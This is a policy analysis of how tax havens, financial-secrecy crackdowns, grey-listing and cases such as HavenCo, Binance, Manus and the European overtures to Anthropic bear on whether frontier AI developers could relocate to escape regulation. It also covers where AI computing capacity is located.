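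Investors probably respond to low taxes only where they trust the government to keep its promises. Dharmapala and Hines studied the assets American companies held in 60 countries in 1999. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 7% more American investment. In the other half, the estimate was below 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

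An AI developer has even more reason than a holding company to care how well its host country is governed, because it cannot move its data centre if the government raises taxes, changes the rules or seizes the chips. A country with weak courts and unpredictable officials is therefore an unlikely haven for frontier AI, however permissive its laws. But an authoritarian government that treats investors reliably could still attract developers, since when Dharmapala and Hines tested the parts of the governance index separately, voice and accountability was the only one without a significant link to haven status.

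The finding about size is less useful for AI developers. A small country cannot affect the worldwide return on capital, so if it taxes foreign investors, they go elsewhere and its residents bear the cost in lower wages and land prices. It also needs little land or electricity to host companies that exist only on paper, but few of the countries on the list could power a frontier AI project.

The study is also limited as a guide to AI because Dharmapala and Hines could not observe what happens when a country sets out to become a haven, or when others try to stop it. Haven status hardly changes over time, so they could only compare countries with one another.

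### The G20 campaign against bank secrecy

Pressure on the havens was mild at first. In 1998 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, began a campaign against what it called harmful tax competition. Jurisdictions outside the organisation promised to be more open and to share information, and by 2004 only five havens still refused, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which also run two of the largest ship registries. But until 2008 most havens declined to sign the treaties that would have put those promises into effect, according to *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014).

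In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 governments threatened economic sanctions against havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days, all the havens had committed to signing them. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

The treaties let a tax authority request information only about a particular taxpayer whom it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made just 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also choose their treaty partners, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing for the countries that were losing tax.

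Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from banks around the world. The figures showed the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They could therefore compare, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries amended their treaty, using country pairs without a treaty to account for general trends.

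Johannesen and Zucman found that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as the two economists think likely, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22%.

Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Each treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven with which it had no treaty. The increase was 1.8% in havens that also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing interest. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD standard, grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while those in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

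Secret recordings of one of France's richest people show how such a move could happen. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty, her wealth manager decided that $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts was no longer safe there. He suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after the press reported on the recordings.

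The havens that signed many treaties might have been losing business for another reason, such as the financial crisis. Johannesen and Zucman checked this by looking at deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. These did not respond to the treaties, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the treaties caused the change. It is harder to say how much tax evasion continued. The data leave out shares and bonds, and they attribute an account held through a Panamanian shell company to Panama. Some people may also have kept their money offshore and begun to declare it. The OECD reported that governments recovered almost €14 billion in tax between 2009 and 2011. But in Switzerland, where the authorities publish the share of interest that Europeans declare, the treaties had no measurable effect on that share.

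Johannesen and Zucman recommended a single agreement covering all havens, in line with a theoretical model by Elsayyad and Konrad. Governments later moved in that direction. Since 2017 most large financial centres have begun to exchange account information automatically, so a tax authority no longer needs to suspect a taxpayer before it can receive their information. The United States has not joined the common standard. Johannesen and Zucman's data end too early to measure the effect of automatic exchange.

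The episode is good evidence that pressure on some hosts can shift business to those that resist it. The shift would probably be slower in AI, because data centres are much harder to move than bank deposits. An agreement that left out a few countries could therefore still delay a frontier project considerably, as long as those countries did not already have the capacity it needed.

### What grey-listing costs a country

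The Financial Action Task Force, whose assessments RUSI wanted to use against ship registries, puts pressure on countries by publishing a "grey list" of those that have serious gaps in their rules against money laundering and have agreed to fix them. The listing doesn't forbid anyone to deal with these countries, but banks may drop customers there because checking them has become more expensive, and investors may take the listing as a warning.

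In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated the effect of gray-listing using quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The main difficulty was isolating that effect, because capital leaves countries for many reasons and a country with lax financial rules may have other problems as well. They therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from data such as interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. They then used a machine-learning method called lasso to select only the variables that helped predict either the capital flows or the listing.

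Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, give or take about three percentage points, when a country joined the grey list. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending all declined. Kida and Paetzold's estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and it fell to 4.8% when they used only one quarter on either side. Grey-listings made up only 0.7% of their observations, and several of the earlier studies they review found little or no effect.

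In a newer Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a much smaller loss, with inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden drop on the date of publication and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Their estimate is lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. Since the two methods gave similar results, their estimate is probably the safer guide. They also found that flows recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss once a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

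A public list of countries that host dangerous AI projects might work similarly. Lenders, insurers and equipment suppliers could become wary of a listed country even if no government banned them from working there. The listing would probably do most damage before a data centre was finished, while the project still needed outside money and machines. It would do less to a country that could pay for the project itself, whereas most countries in Kida and Paetzold's sample rely on foreign capital. Both studies measure a listing's economic effects on a country, but neither tested whether grey-listing reduced money laundering, so they leave open whether a similar list would deter countries from hosting dangerous AI projects.

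### The global minimum tax

Governments can also remove the gain from using havens without putting pressure on the havens themselves. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay tax of at least 15% in every country where they report profits. If a group pays less in a haven, the haven may collect the difference. If the haven does not, the parent company's home country may, and if the home country does not either, other countries where the group does business may.

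In the software example, the subsidiary paid 5% on its $80 million. A top-up to 15% would cost the group another $8 million a year, leaving aside the deductions that the rules allow for staff and equipment. This would cut the annual saving from the licence arrangement from $16 million to $8 million. The haven has a reason to collect the extra tax itself, because otherwise another government can collect it. Bermuda, which had gone without a corporate income tax for a long time, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals from 2025.

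The United States never adopted these rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the top-ups to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from top-ups that foreign governments charge on profits earned outside their own borders, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The 147 countries and jurisdictions negotiating through the OECD accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. American groups still owe any top-up that a haven charges on profits reported there, and they remain subject to the United States' own minimum tax on foreign income.

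Countries where AI developers sell their products could try something similar, reducing the gain from moving by making developers meet the same safety requirements wherever they train their models. The American exemption is a bad sign for such a plan, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their main rivals are American, and the US government has shown that it can win special treatment for its companies by threatening retaliation. Late enforcement would also be less useful for AI than for tax, because a government can collect unpaid tax years later with interest but cannot undo a dangerous training run by imposing the missing safeguards afterwards.

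### HavenCo and the limits of a weak host

HavenCo came much closer than any tax scheme to what people imagine when they talk about an AI developer escaping regulation. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) recounts the company's history. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs put servers on Sealand, a Second World War anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. HavenCo offered to store material that was illegal in other countries and keep it out of reach of their courts. Its intended customers included online casinos and companies that wanted to protect their records from subpoenas.

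HavenCo's founders disliked government control of the internet, but their business relied on law. Other countries had to treat Sealand as a state, or at least leave it alone, and Sealand had to keep its promises to HavenCo.

Sealand's claim to be a state was weak. A British court had acquitted Bates of firearms offences in 1968 because the platform was outside British waters, and he treated this as support for his claim. But in 1978 a court in Cologne ruled that Sealand was not a state, and Bates's attempts to win recognition from other governments failed. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which brought the platform inside them. Sealand also needed outside help when it caught fire in 2006, and a British rescue helicopter and a firefighting tug responded.

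Sealand's promises to HavenCo were no stronger. It had a constitution but no independent courts or officials to enforce it. After a group of men seized the platform in 1978, Bates recaptured it and presided over their trial himself. HavenCo's founders knew that a host could turn on a business. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a post by Grimmelmann on a legal blog, this kind of worry was one reason they had left Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, for Sealand, where a single family made the rules.

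HavenCo soon ran into trouble, and Grimmelmann writes that it failed "not from too much law, but too little". In his account, the dot-com crash did more to cut Sealand's network links than any government did. As the business faltered, Sealand allegedly nationalised it. HavenCo could hardly ask a British court for protection after rejecting Britain's authority over Sealand.

That conclusion fits what Dharmapala and Hines found about tax havens, and it would apply more strongly to a frontier project. A developer would have far more money at risk from its host's decisions and would need chips, fuel and network connections from other countries. Proposals for floating data centres face the same dependence on other countries. However, HavenCo was a single small company, and it failed before any government had seriously tried to close it. Its history illustrates the risk of choosing a weak host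 but is little guide to what a strong one could do.

### Binance and the reach of a market state

Binance claimed that it did not need a host country. Changpeng Zhao founded the exchange in China in 2017 and moved it abroad that year when China shut down cryptocurrency trading. It later operated from Japan and announced plans for Malta, but regulators in both countries said they had not licensed it. Zhao began saying that Binance had no headquarters. Its main holding company was in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in many countries, and customers could open an account from almost anywhere.

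In November 2023 Binance nevertheless pleaded guilty in a federal court in Seattle and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. It admitted breaking American laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain a proper programme against money laundering and stepped down as chief executive.

US prosecutors could pursue Binance mainly because it had American customers. US rules on money transmission apply to a business based anywhere in the world if it does a substantial part of its work in the United States. Such a business has to register with the Treasury, verify its customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. According to the Justice Department, Binance earned about $1.6 billion from American users between 2017 and 2022 without meeting these requirements. It opened a separate exchange for Americans in 2019, but kept some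 of its largest American traders on the main platform and encouraged them to hide where they were.

The sanctions charge also depended on Binance's American customers. Binance's software matched buyers with sellers automatically and did not stop Americans from trading with people in Iran. Americans may not do business with Iran without a licence, so each of these matches caused an American to break the law. The Justice Department counted almost $900 million of such trades between 2018 and 2022. The charge applied regardless of where Binance kept its servers or registered its companies.

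Prosecutors had less power over Zhao himself. He lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and he flew to Seattle voluntarily to plead guilty. He probably did so for commercial reasons. A large exchange needs banks and business partners, many of which depend on access to dollars and would hesitate to work with a company under American indictment. The settlement allowed Binance to keep operating outside the United States, with monitors checking its compliance.

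Enforcement also depended on American politics. Zhao served four months in prison in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Two months later Binance, which had claimed to need no home base, obtained licences for its global platform from Abu Dhabi's financial regulator.

An AI developer that sold its models to Americans could expect to face US prosecution, as Binance did, even if it spread its staff and companies over a dozen countries. Prosecutors would not have this leverage over a developer that worked only for its host government. Binance also became the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world in the six years between its founding and its guilty plea. A frontier AI project might need much less time to build the system that other states wanted to prevent.

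## AI companies that moved, threatened to move or were invited

AI developers have had much less to escape from than Binance, which left China because the government shut down its trade, and few of them have moved. The best-documented cases are two occasions when OpenAI's leaders raised or reportedly discussed leaving a jurisdiction, several dozen models that American companies released late or not at all in Europe, the start-up Manus's move from China to Singapore, and three European approaches to Anthropic. These cases are too few to show how often companies move. Newspapers also tend to miss less visible decisions, such as where to open the next office or rent more chips, so jurisdiction shopping may be more common than these cases suggest.

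### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured Europe while lawmakers there were still negotiating the AI Act. He told an audience in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, but that "if we can't, we'll cease operating," according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules protected citizens and were not negotiable. Two days after making the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave, as DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports.

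Since OpenAI was already based in the United States, Altman was threatening only to withhold a product. He also spoke before lawmakers had settled the text, when a warning could have the most effect. He told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating", but that he had heard it would be pulled back. His remarks show that OpenAI wanted changes to the draft, but they are weak evidence that it would have given up the European market, because he withdrew the threat before anyone had to act on it.

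The second case arose in California in 2025, when OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit, was trying to restructure around a new for-profit company. $19 billion of funding depended on the change. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted the state's attorney general to ensure the plan complied with charity law. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "no plans to leave". Bisnow's *Report says OpenAI could leave California but company denies it* reports that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of office space.

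Moving OpenAI's headquarters would probably not have ended the California attorney general's involvement. State law lets him supervise out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. To escape his supervision, OpenAI would also have had to move its assets and business out of the state, at a time when it was trying to reassure investors. Delaware's authorities were reviewing the plan too.

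OpenAI and the state instead reached an agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed that October. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit's headquarters in California and to put the new company's there too, as long as this remained compatible with the directors' legal duties. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state, and he may hire experts to review such a move at OpenAI's expense.

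The notice requirement is a mild form of exit control. California cannot veto a move under the agreement, but it has three weeks to look for legal grounds to stop one. The requirement covers only OpenAI's headquarters, so the company can still build data centres and hire staff elsewhere.

The agreement also contains safety terms, although the dispute was about charity law. A committee of the nonprofit's board keeps its power to halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's risk thresholds, and the nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to that power. The talk of leaving did not stop California from winning concessions. It may still have softened the state's demands, but neither side has published the earlier drafts that would show whether it did.

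### Warnings of flight in policy debates

Companies also warn that developers may leave when they lobby governments. In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic warned that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the country did not meet their energy needs. It added that authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies. The warning was about electricity, so it is not evidence that safety laws drive developers away.

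OpenAI and Google made a different argument in their submissions, emphasising competition from abroad. OpenAI wrote that state AI laws could weaken US competitiveness and national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Politicians often treat the fear of foreign competition and the fear of relocation as the same thing, but Chinese developers could overtake American ones even if no American company moved.

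The legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes these submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and criticises the thinking behind them. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks it depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than risk.

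The second assumption is the most relevant to relocation, because rules that hardly burden a developer give it little reason to leave. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison has some value for AI, because a data centre, like a factory, is expensive to move.

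His claim about investment is harder to accept. He reports in the same paper that the United States attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 and China $9.3 billion. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, while China already required developers to file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments. These figures make it hard to argue that investors seek out regulation, though they do not show that investors avoid it, because America's larger capital markets and better access to chips probably explain most of the gap.

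On the first assumption, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that leads in AI last months rather than years. If he is right, a country would lose less than it fears when a developer leaves, because others would soon match that developer's capabilities. By the same reasoning, a country that restrained its own developers would only briefly delay the point at which foreign ones reached the same capabilities.

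Abiri also describes how competition can loosen rules even when no company has moved. China's draft rules on generative AI would have required a licence before release, but the final version of July 2023 dropped it. Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous", and Abiri connects the change to Beijing's wish to stay competitive. Governments that already worry about falling behind may take a company's threat to leave more seriously than it deserves.

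### Models that arrive late

AI companies have held back products far more often than they have left a jurisdiction. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, from June 2018 to May 2026. About 11% were late or never released in the EU, and 7% in Britain.

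The researchers then used public sources to find the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. They counted 68 cases. A release that was late in both places was apparently counted twice, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to roughly that number. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation, though other causes may have contributed. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

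These attributions are the weakest part of the study, which has not gone through formal peer review. Public explanations for a delay often come from the company itself, which may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product was unfinished. The share of delays that GovAI attributes to regulation could therefore be too high. The count of late releases is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's explanation.

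Data protection law caused most of the regulatory trouble, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Tools for images, audio and live video faced more obstacles than text tools. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, emphasises that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The study therefore cannot show how companies will react now that the Commission can enforce the rules.

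The EU's rate is higher than Britain's even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applied to language models. This lends some support to the argument, made without data in the Observer opinion piece, that companies care more about how predictable a regime is than how strict it is. But this is only one comparison, and harsher enforcement could explain the gap without any difference in predictability.

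A company can delay a European release without moving any of its training, so none of this was relocation. The study measured where companies released their models, which is not direct evidence of where they would choose to train them.

The timing of AI releases in Europe gives some evidence of market states' leverage. If companies readily gave up European customers, a developer in a haven could ignore European rules too. But most releases arrived on time, and some of the delays were limited. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked the most capable model available, reached Europeans as a web app 71 days late, but European software developers could build products on it as soon as American ones could. Meta was the most willing to hold models back, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

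Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or Britain. The researchers suggest that regulators had clarified the rules and that the companies had built up compliance staff and stood to gain more from selling widely. They think American national security policy, as in the June directive to Anthropic, may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

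Withholding products can still put pressure on a market state. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, who wants policymakers to consider rollout delays when they design AI rules. By July 2026 the European Parliament was considering changes meant to make the EU's data rules more workable for AI development. Delayed products were only one argument for the changes, but developers that wanted the changes did not need to threaten to relocate.

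### Manus and the route through Singapore

Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). The company makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out complex tasks, such as building a website, with little supervision. Its founders first developed their product in China. The move came almost immediately after the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus that year and the US Treasury raised questions about the investment. Manus also shed its Chinese operations.

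The move was jurisdiction shopping, but American investment rules seem to have prompted it rather than a Chinese safety law, so it is poor evidence of how a developer would react to a law on dangerous models.

Less than six months after moving staff and technology to Singapore, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese authorities then examined whether it should have obtained an export licence before the move. They were also worried that other start-ups would follow. Michael Wade, a professor at IMD Business School, described their review in *When Singapore-based firms clash with Chinese regulators* (The Straits Times, March 2026).

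On 27 April the authorities barred foreign investment in Manus and told the companies to undo the sale. The next day, state television said China was prohibiting "washing-style" overseas expansion, according to The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*. The phrase refers to "Singapore-washing", in which a company founded in China uses Singapore to give itself a more international identity.

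Meta did not fight the order. Semafor suggests it may not have wanted to risk the billions of dollars a year it earns from advertising in China. At the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus cancelled the sale and said it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

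Singapore did not publicly resist China's intervention. In July one of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said the intervention had not violated Singaporean law, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He added that a technology company's home government decides, on national security grounds, whether the company may leave for Singapore. A host that takes this position gives a relocated company little protection from its home government.

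Wade's article helps explain why Singapore was so careful. Singapore's exports and imports are worth more than three times its GDP, so it would suffer badly if China or the United States restricted the flow of technology. Wade warned that if Chinese companies called themselves Singaporean while keeping their engineers and data in China, Washington might tighten its controls on Singapore-based firms and Beijing might retaliate. None of these accounts mentions a Chinese threat against Singapore, and China may not have needed one. It could put pressure on the founders, two of whom it reportedly barred from leaving the country, and on a buyer with revenue to lose.

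Some analysts think Manus's experience has closed this route. Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told The Straits Times that "this road is over" for Chinese technology companies hoping to pass as Singaporean. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering unwinding their overseas holding structures.

Others believe that Manus used the route badly. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that companies are supposed to plan such a move as part of their operations and not leave it to the last minute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the sale to Meta "quite bold". Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong considers Manus an "extreme outlier", because most Chinese AI firms that expand abroad only add a second headquarters or an international subsidiary.

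The two readings mostly apply to different companies. After the order, it would be very risky to build an AI company in China, move it to Singapore and sell it to an American buyer within months. A firm that keeps its Chinese base and opens an office abroad runs much less risk. Dai Menghao, a lawyer in Shanghai who advises such firms, told The Straits Times that he did not expect China to bar them from setting up in places like Singapore.

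The order may also encourage some people to leave sooner. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI firms in Singapore, expects founders to go before they have incorporated a company in China or developed anything there that the authorities could claim. The founders who told Hindustan Times that they would not return to China fit his forecast. The reported travel restrictions on AI researchers and their relatives are also consistent with it, since they suggest that the authorities do not think controlling companies is enough.

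It is unclear whether Manus left with Beijing's consent. Semafor writes that the company reportedly secured approval for its move, but in Wade's account regulators were asking whether it should have had an export licence. Both could be true if one office approved the new headquarters and another was responsible for technology exports, but neither account confirms this. If Manus never had permission, other founders might protect themselves by asking for it. If it did, the authorities can let a company leave and still undo its sale months later.

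Shein, a fast-fashion company, had a similar experience. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and planned to list its shares in New York and later in London, but the plans stalled when it failed to get approval from Chinese regulators. It later applied to list in Hong Kong, and its founder reaffirmed its Chinese roots. In both cases the company could relocate but could not complete a large deal abroad without China's agreement.

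Manus was also far smaller than a frontier developer. Meta was to pay $2 billion for it, while investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in early 2026. Accounts of its move don't mention data centres, which would be the hardest part of a frontier project to relocate. Chinese companies that keep their headquarters at home and train models abroad come closer to solving that problem.

### Invitations to Anthropic

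Anthropic's conflict with the US government led politicians and officials in three European countries to court it. The company had refused to remove contract terms that prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth then declared it a supply chain risk. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

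In March, Matthias Mieves wrote to German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to offer Anthropic a new base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. Mieves is the digital policy spokesperson of the Social Democrats, the junior partner in Germany's coalition government. He also proposed an alliance of European investors, including pension funds, and a guarantee that the Commission and leading European countries would work with the company in future. DW's *AI* (2026) quotes him as admitting that the chance of success was low.

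Daniel Abbou, the head of a German AI industry association, liked the idea but thought it unrealistic. He said that Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors, that the company depended on American cloud services and capital markets, and that moving could endanger its contracts and funding. Demand for its products was still growing fast despite the conflict, he said, so losing government contracts did not mean losing its American business. He preferred a joint European laboratory with Anthropic, which might keep researchers from leaving for the United States.

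Britain's proposals were more modest. Officials at its technology ministry suggested that Anthropic expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as in the United States, according to several people who knew of the plans (AI News, 2026). The prime minister's office supported the proposals, and officials intended to present them to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he visited in late May. The company already had around 200 employees in Britain and had appointed Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, as an adviser.

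By the time AI News reported on these plans in April, Anthropic needed a refuge less urgently. It had sued over the supply chain designation, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably broken the law. The Pentagon appealed, but a company that can defend itself in its home state's courts has less reason to leave.

In June, after Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that the EU should explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" within its borders. *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he suggested offering the company legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, but did not explain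 how the plan would work. The proposal could have meant anything from a European subsidiary to an equity stake. Virkkunen's office had not publicly responded when The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) appeared the next day.

Anthropic did not move to any of the three countries.

These approaches differ from the usual picture of a regulatory haven. Anthropic was in trouble in the United States because it would not loosen its safeguards, and the Europeans presented this refusal as a reason to want the company. Mieves argued that its concern for the individual suited European law. If Anthropic had accepted, it would have moved to a jurisdiction with more binding rules on AI than the United States.

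The British case is less clear. AI News reports that the government presents Britain as a less constrained place for AI companies than the United States or the EU, which could appeal both to a developer that wants to keep its safeguards and to one that wants to drop them. Austria mainly wanted access to advanced models, so it would have the same interest in hosting a less cautious developer that could supply them. The invitations therefore show that a host can want a frontier developer without offering lax rules, but not that these hosts would turn away a company fleeing a safety law.

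None of the three approaches, as reported, included the chips or electricity that Anthropic would need to train its models in Europe. The British proposals did not require either, because Anthropic could have accepted a larger London office and a second share listing without moving any data centres.

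## Where AI computing capacity is and who controls it

The European invitations to Anthropic did not include computing capacity, and few countries could have offered enough. Because computing capacity is so hard to move, its location largely determines which states could serve as havens. More than half of the world's capacity is probably in the United States, and American companies run much of the rest. Yet Chinese developers have trained models abroad on American chips that they could not legally import, while keeping their headquarters and most of their staff at home.

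### Chips, power and building time

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work as one machine. Nvidia's H100, the most powerful chip for this purpose in 2023, draws up to 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and roughly twice that with the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. Elon Musk's xAI had about that many chips at its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 2024. A newer project, which was to supply Anthropic with a million Amazon chips, needs 2.2 gigawatts, about fifteen times as much as the H100 cluster. The campus that American and Emirati leaders announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 would eventually need 5 gigawatts.

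Getting that much electricity can take years. In parts of the United States, developers wait that long for a grid connection, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), even though the country is among the fastest at getting power to new sites. Permits, environmental reviews and shortages of equipment and skilled builders can add to the delay. Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a power plant beside the data centre, but they then compete for a limited supply of gas turbines. xAI said it built its Memphis cluster in 122 days, using an empty factory and gas turbines brought to the site. A developer can therefore build faster than usual, but only if its suppliers and local officials cooperate.

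Only a few companies supply advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes a supply chain in which the American company Nvidia leads the design of AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A developer that moved abroad against Washington's wishes would still depend on these companies for new chips, and Washington can block many of their exports.

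Estimates of the American share of world computing capacity depend on what they count. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 54% from Synergy Research Group, a market research company. Synergy counted the data centres of the largest cloud and internet companies, which also store files and run websites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) counts only AI computers and puts the American share at about 75% of total performance and China's at 15%, though its data covered only a minority of the world's AI computers. Both estimates date from 2025.

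### Which countries had the chips in 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied which countries could regulate AI through the machines on their territory. In October 2023 they listed the cloud regions of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and customers choose the region where their work runs. For each of the 187 regions, they recorded which of five types of Nvidia chip a customer could rent. The H100 and the older A100 are suited to training large models. The V100, from 2017, may be too slow for that but can still run finished models.

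The United States, China and 15 other places, counting Hong Kong separately, offered at least one of the two better chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this group the "Compute North". Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100. The rest of the world, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips for rent from these providers. The table shows how many cloud regions some of the countries had, and how many of those regions offered each chip.

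| Country | All cloud regions | Regions with H100 | Regions with A100 | Regions with V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

American export controls explain why no cloud region in China offered the H100, but not why most other countries had only older chips. To find out, Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from cloud companies. Large-scale training began in the United States, and providers put their best chips there. Developers elsewhere could usually send training jobs to American data centres with little loss of performance, so their demand did not lead providers to build locally. Distance matters more when running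 a finished model, since a voice assistant, for example, responds more slowly when the server is far away. Providers therefore spread the older chips more widely.

A developer that can train its model thousands of miles away to use better chips can also do so to avoid a rule, a practice known as compute shopping.

The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few A100s counted as much as one with thousands. It also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. The people interviewed thought that counting chips would have widened the American lead. The study's age is a bigger problem for the question of havens. In October 2023 Malaysia had a single region with old chips, and the Emirates had no region with any of the chips the census covered. Two years later Chinese companies were training leading models in Malaysia, and Abu Dhabi had been promised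 one of the world's largest AI campuses. A country with little AI compute can evidently become a serious host within a few years if foreign companies bring the chips.

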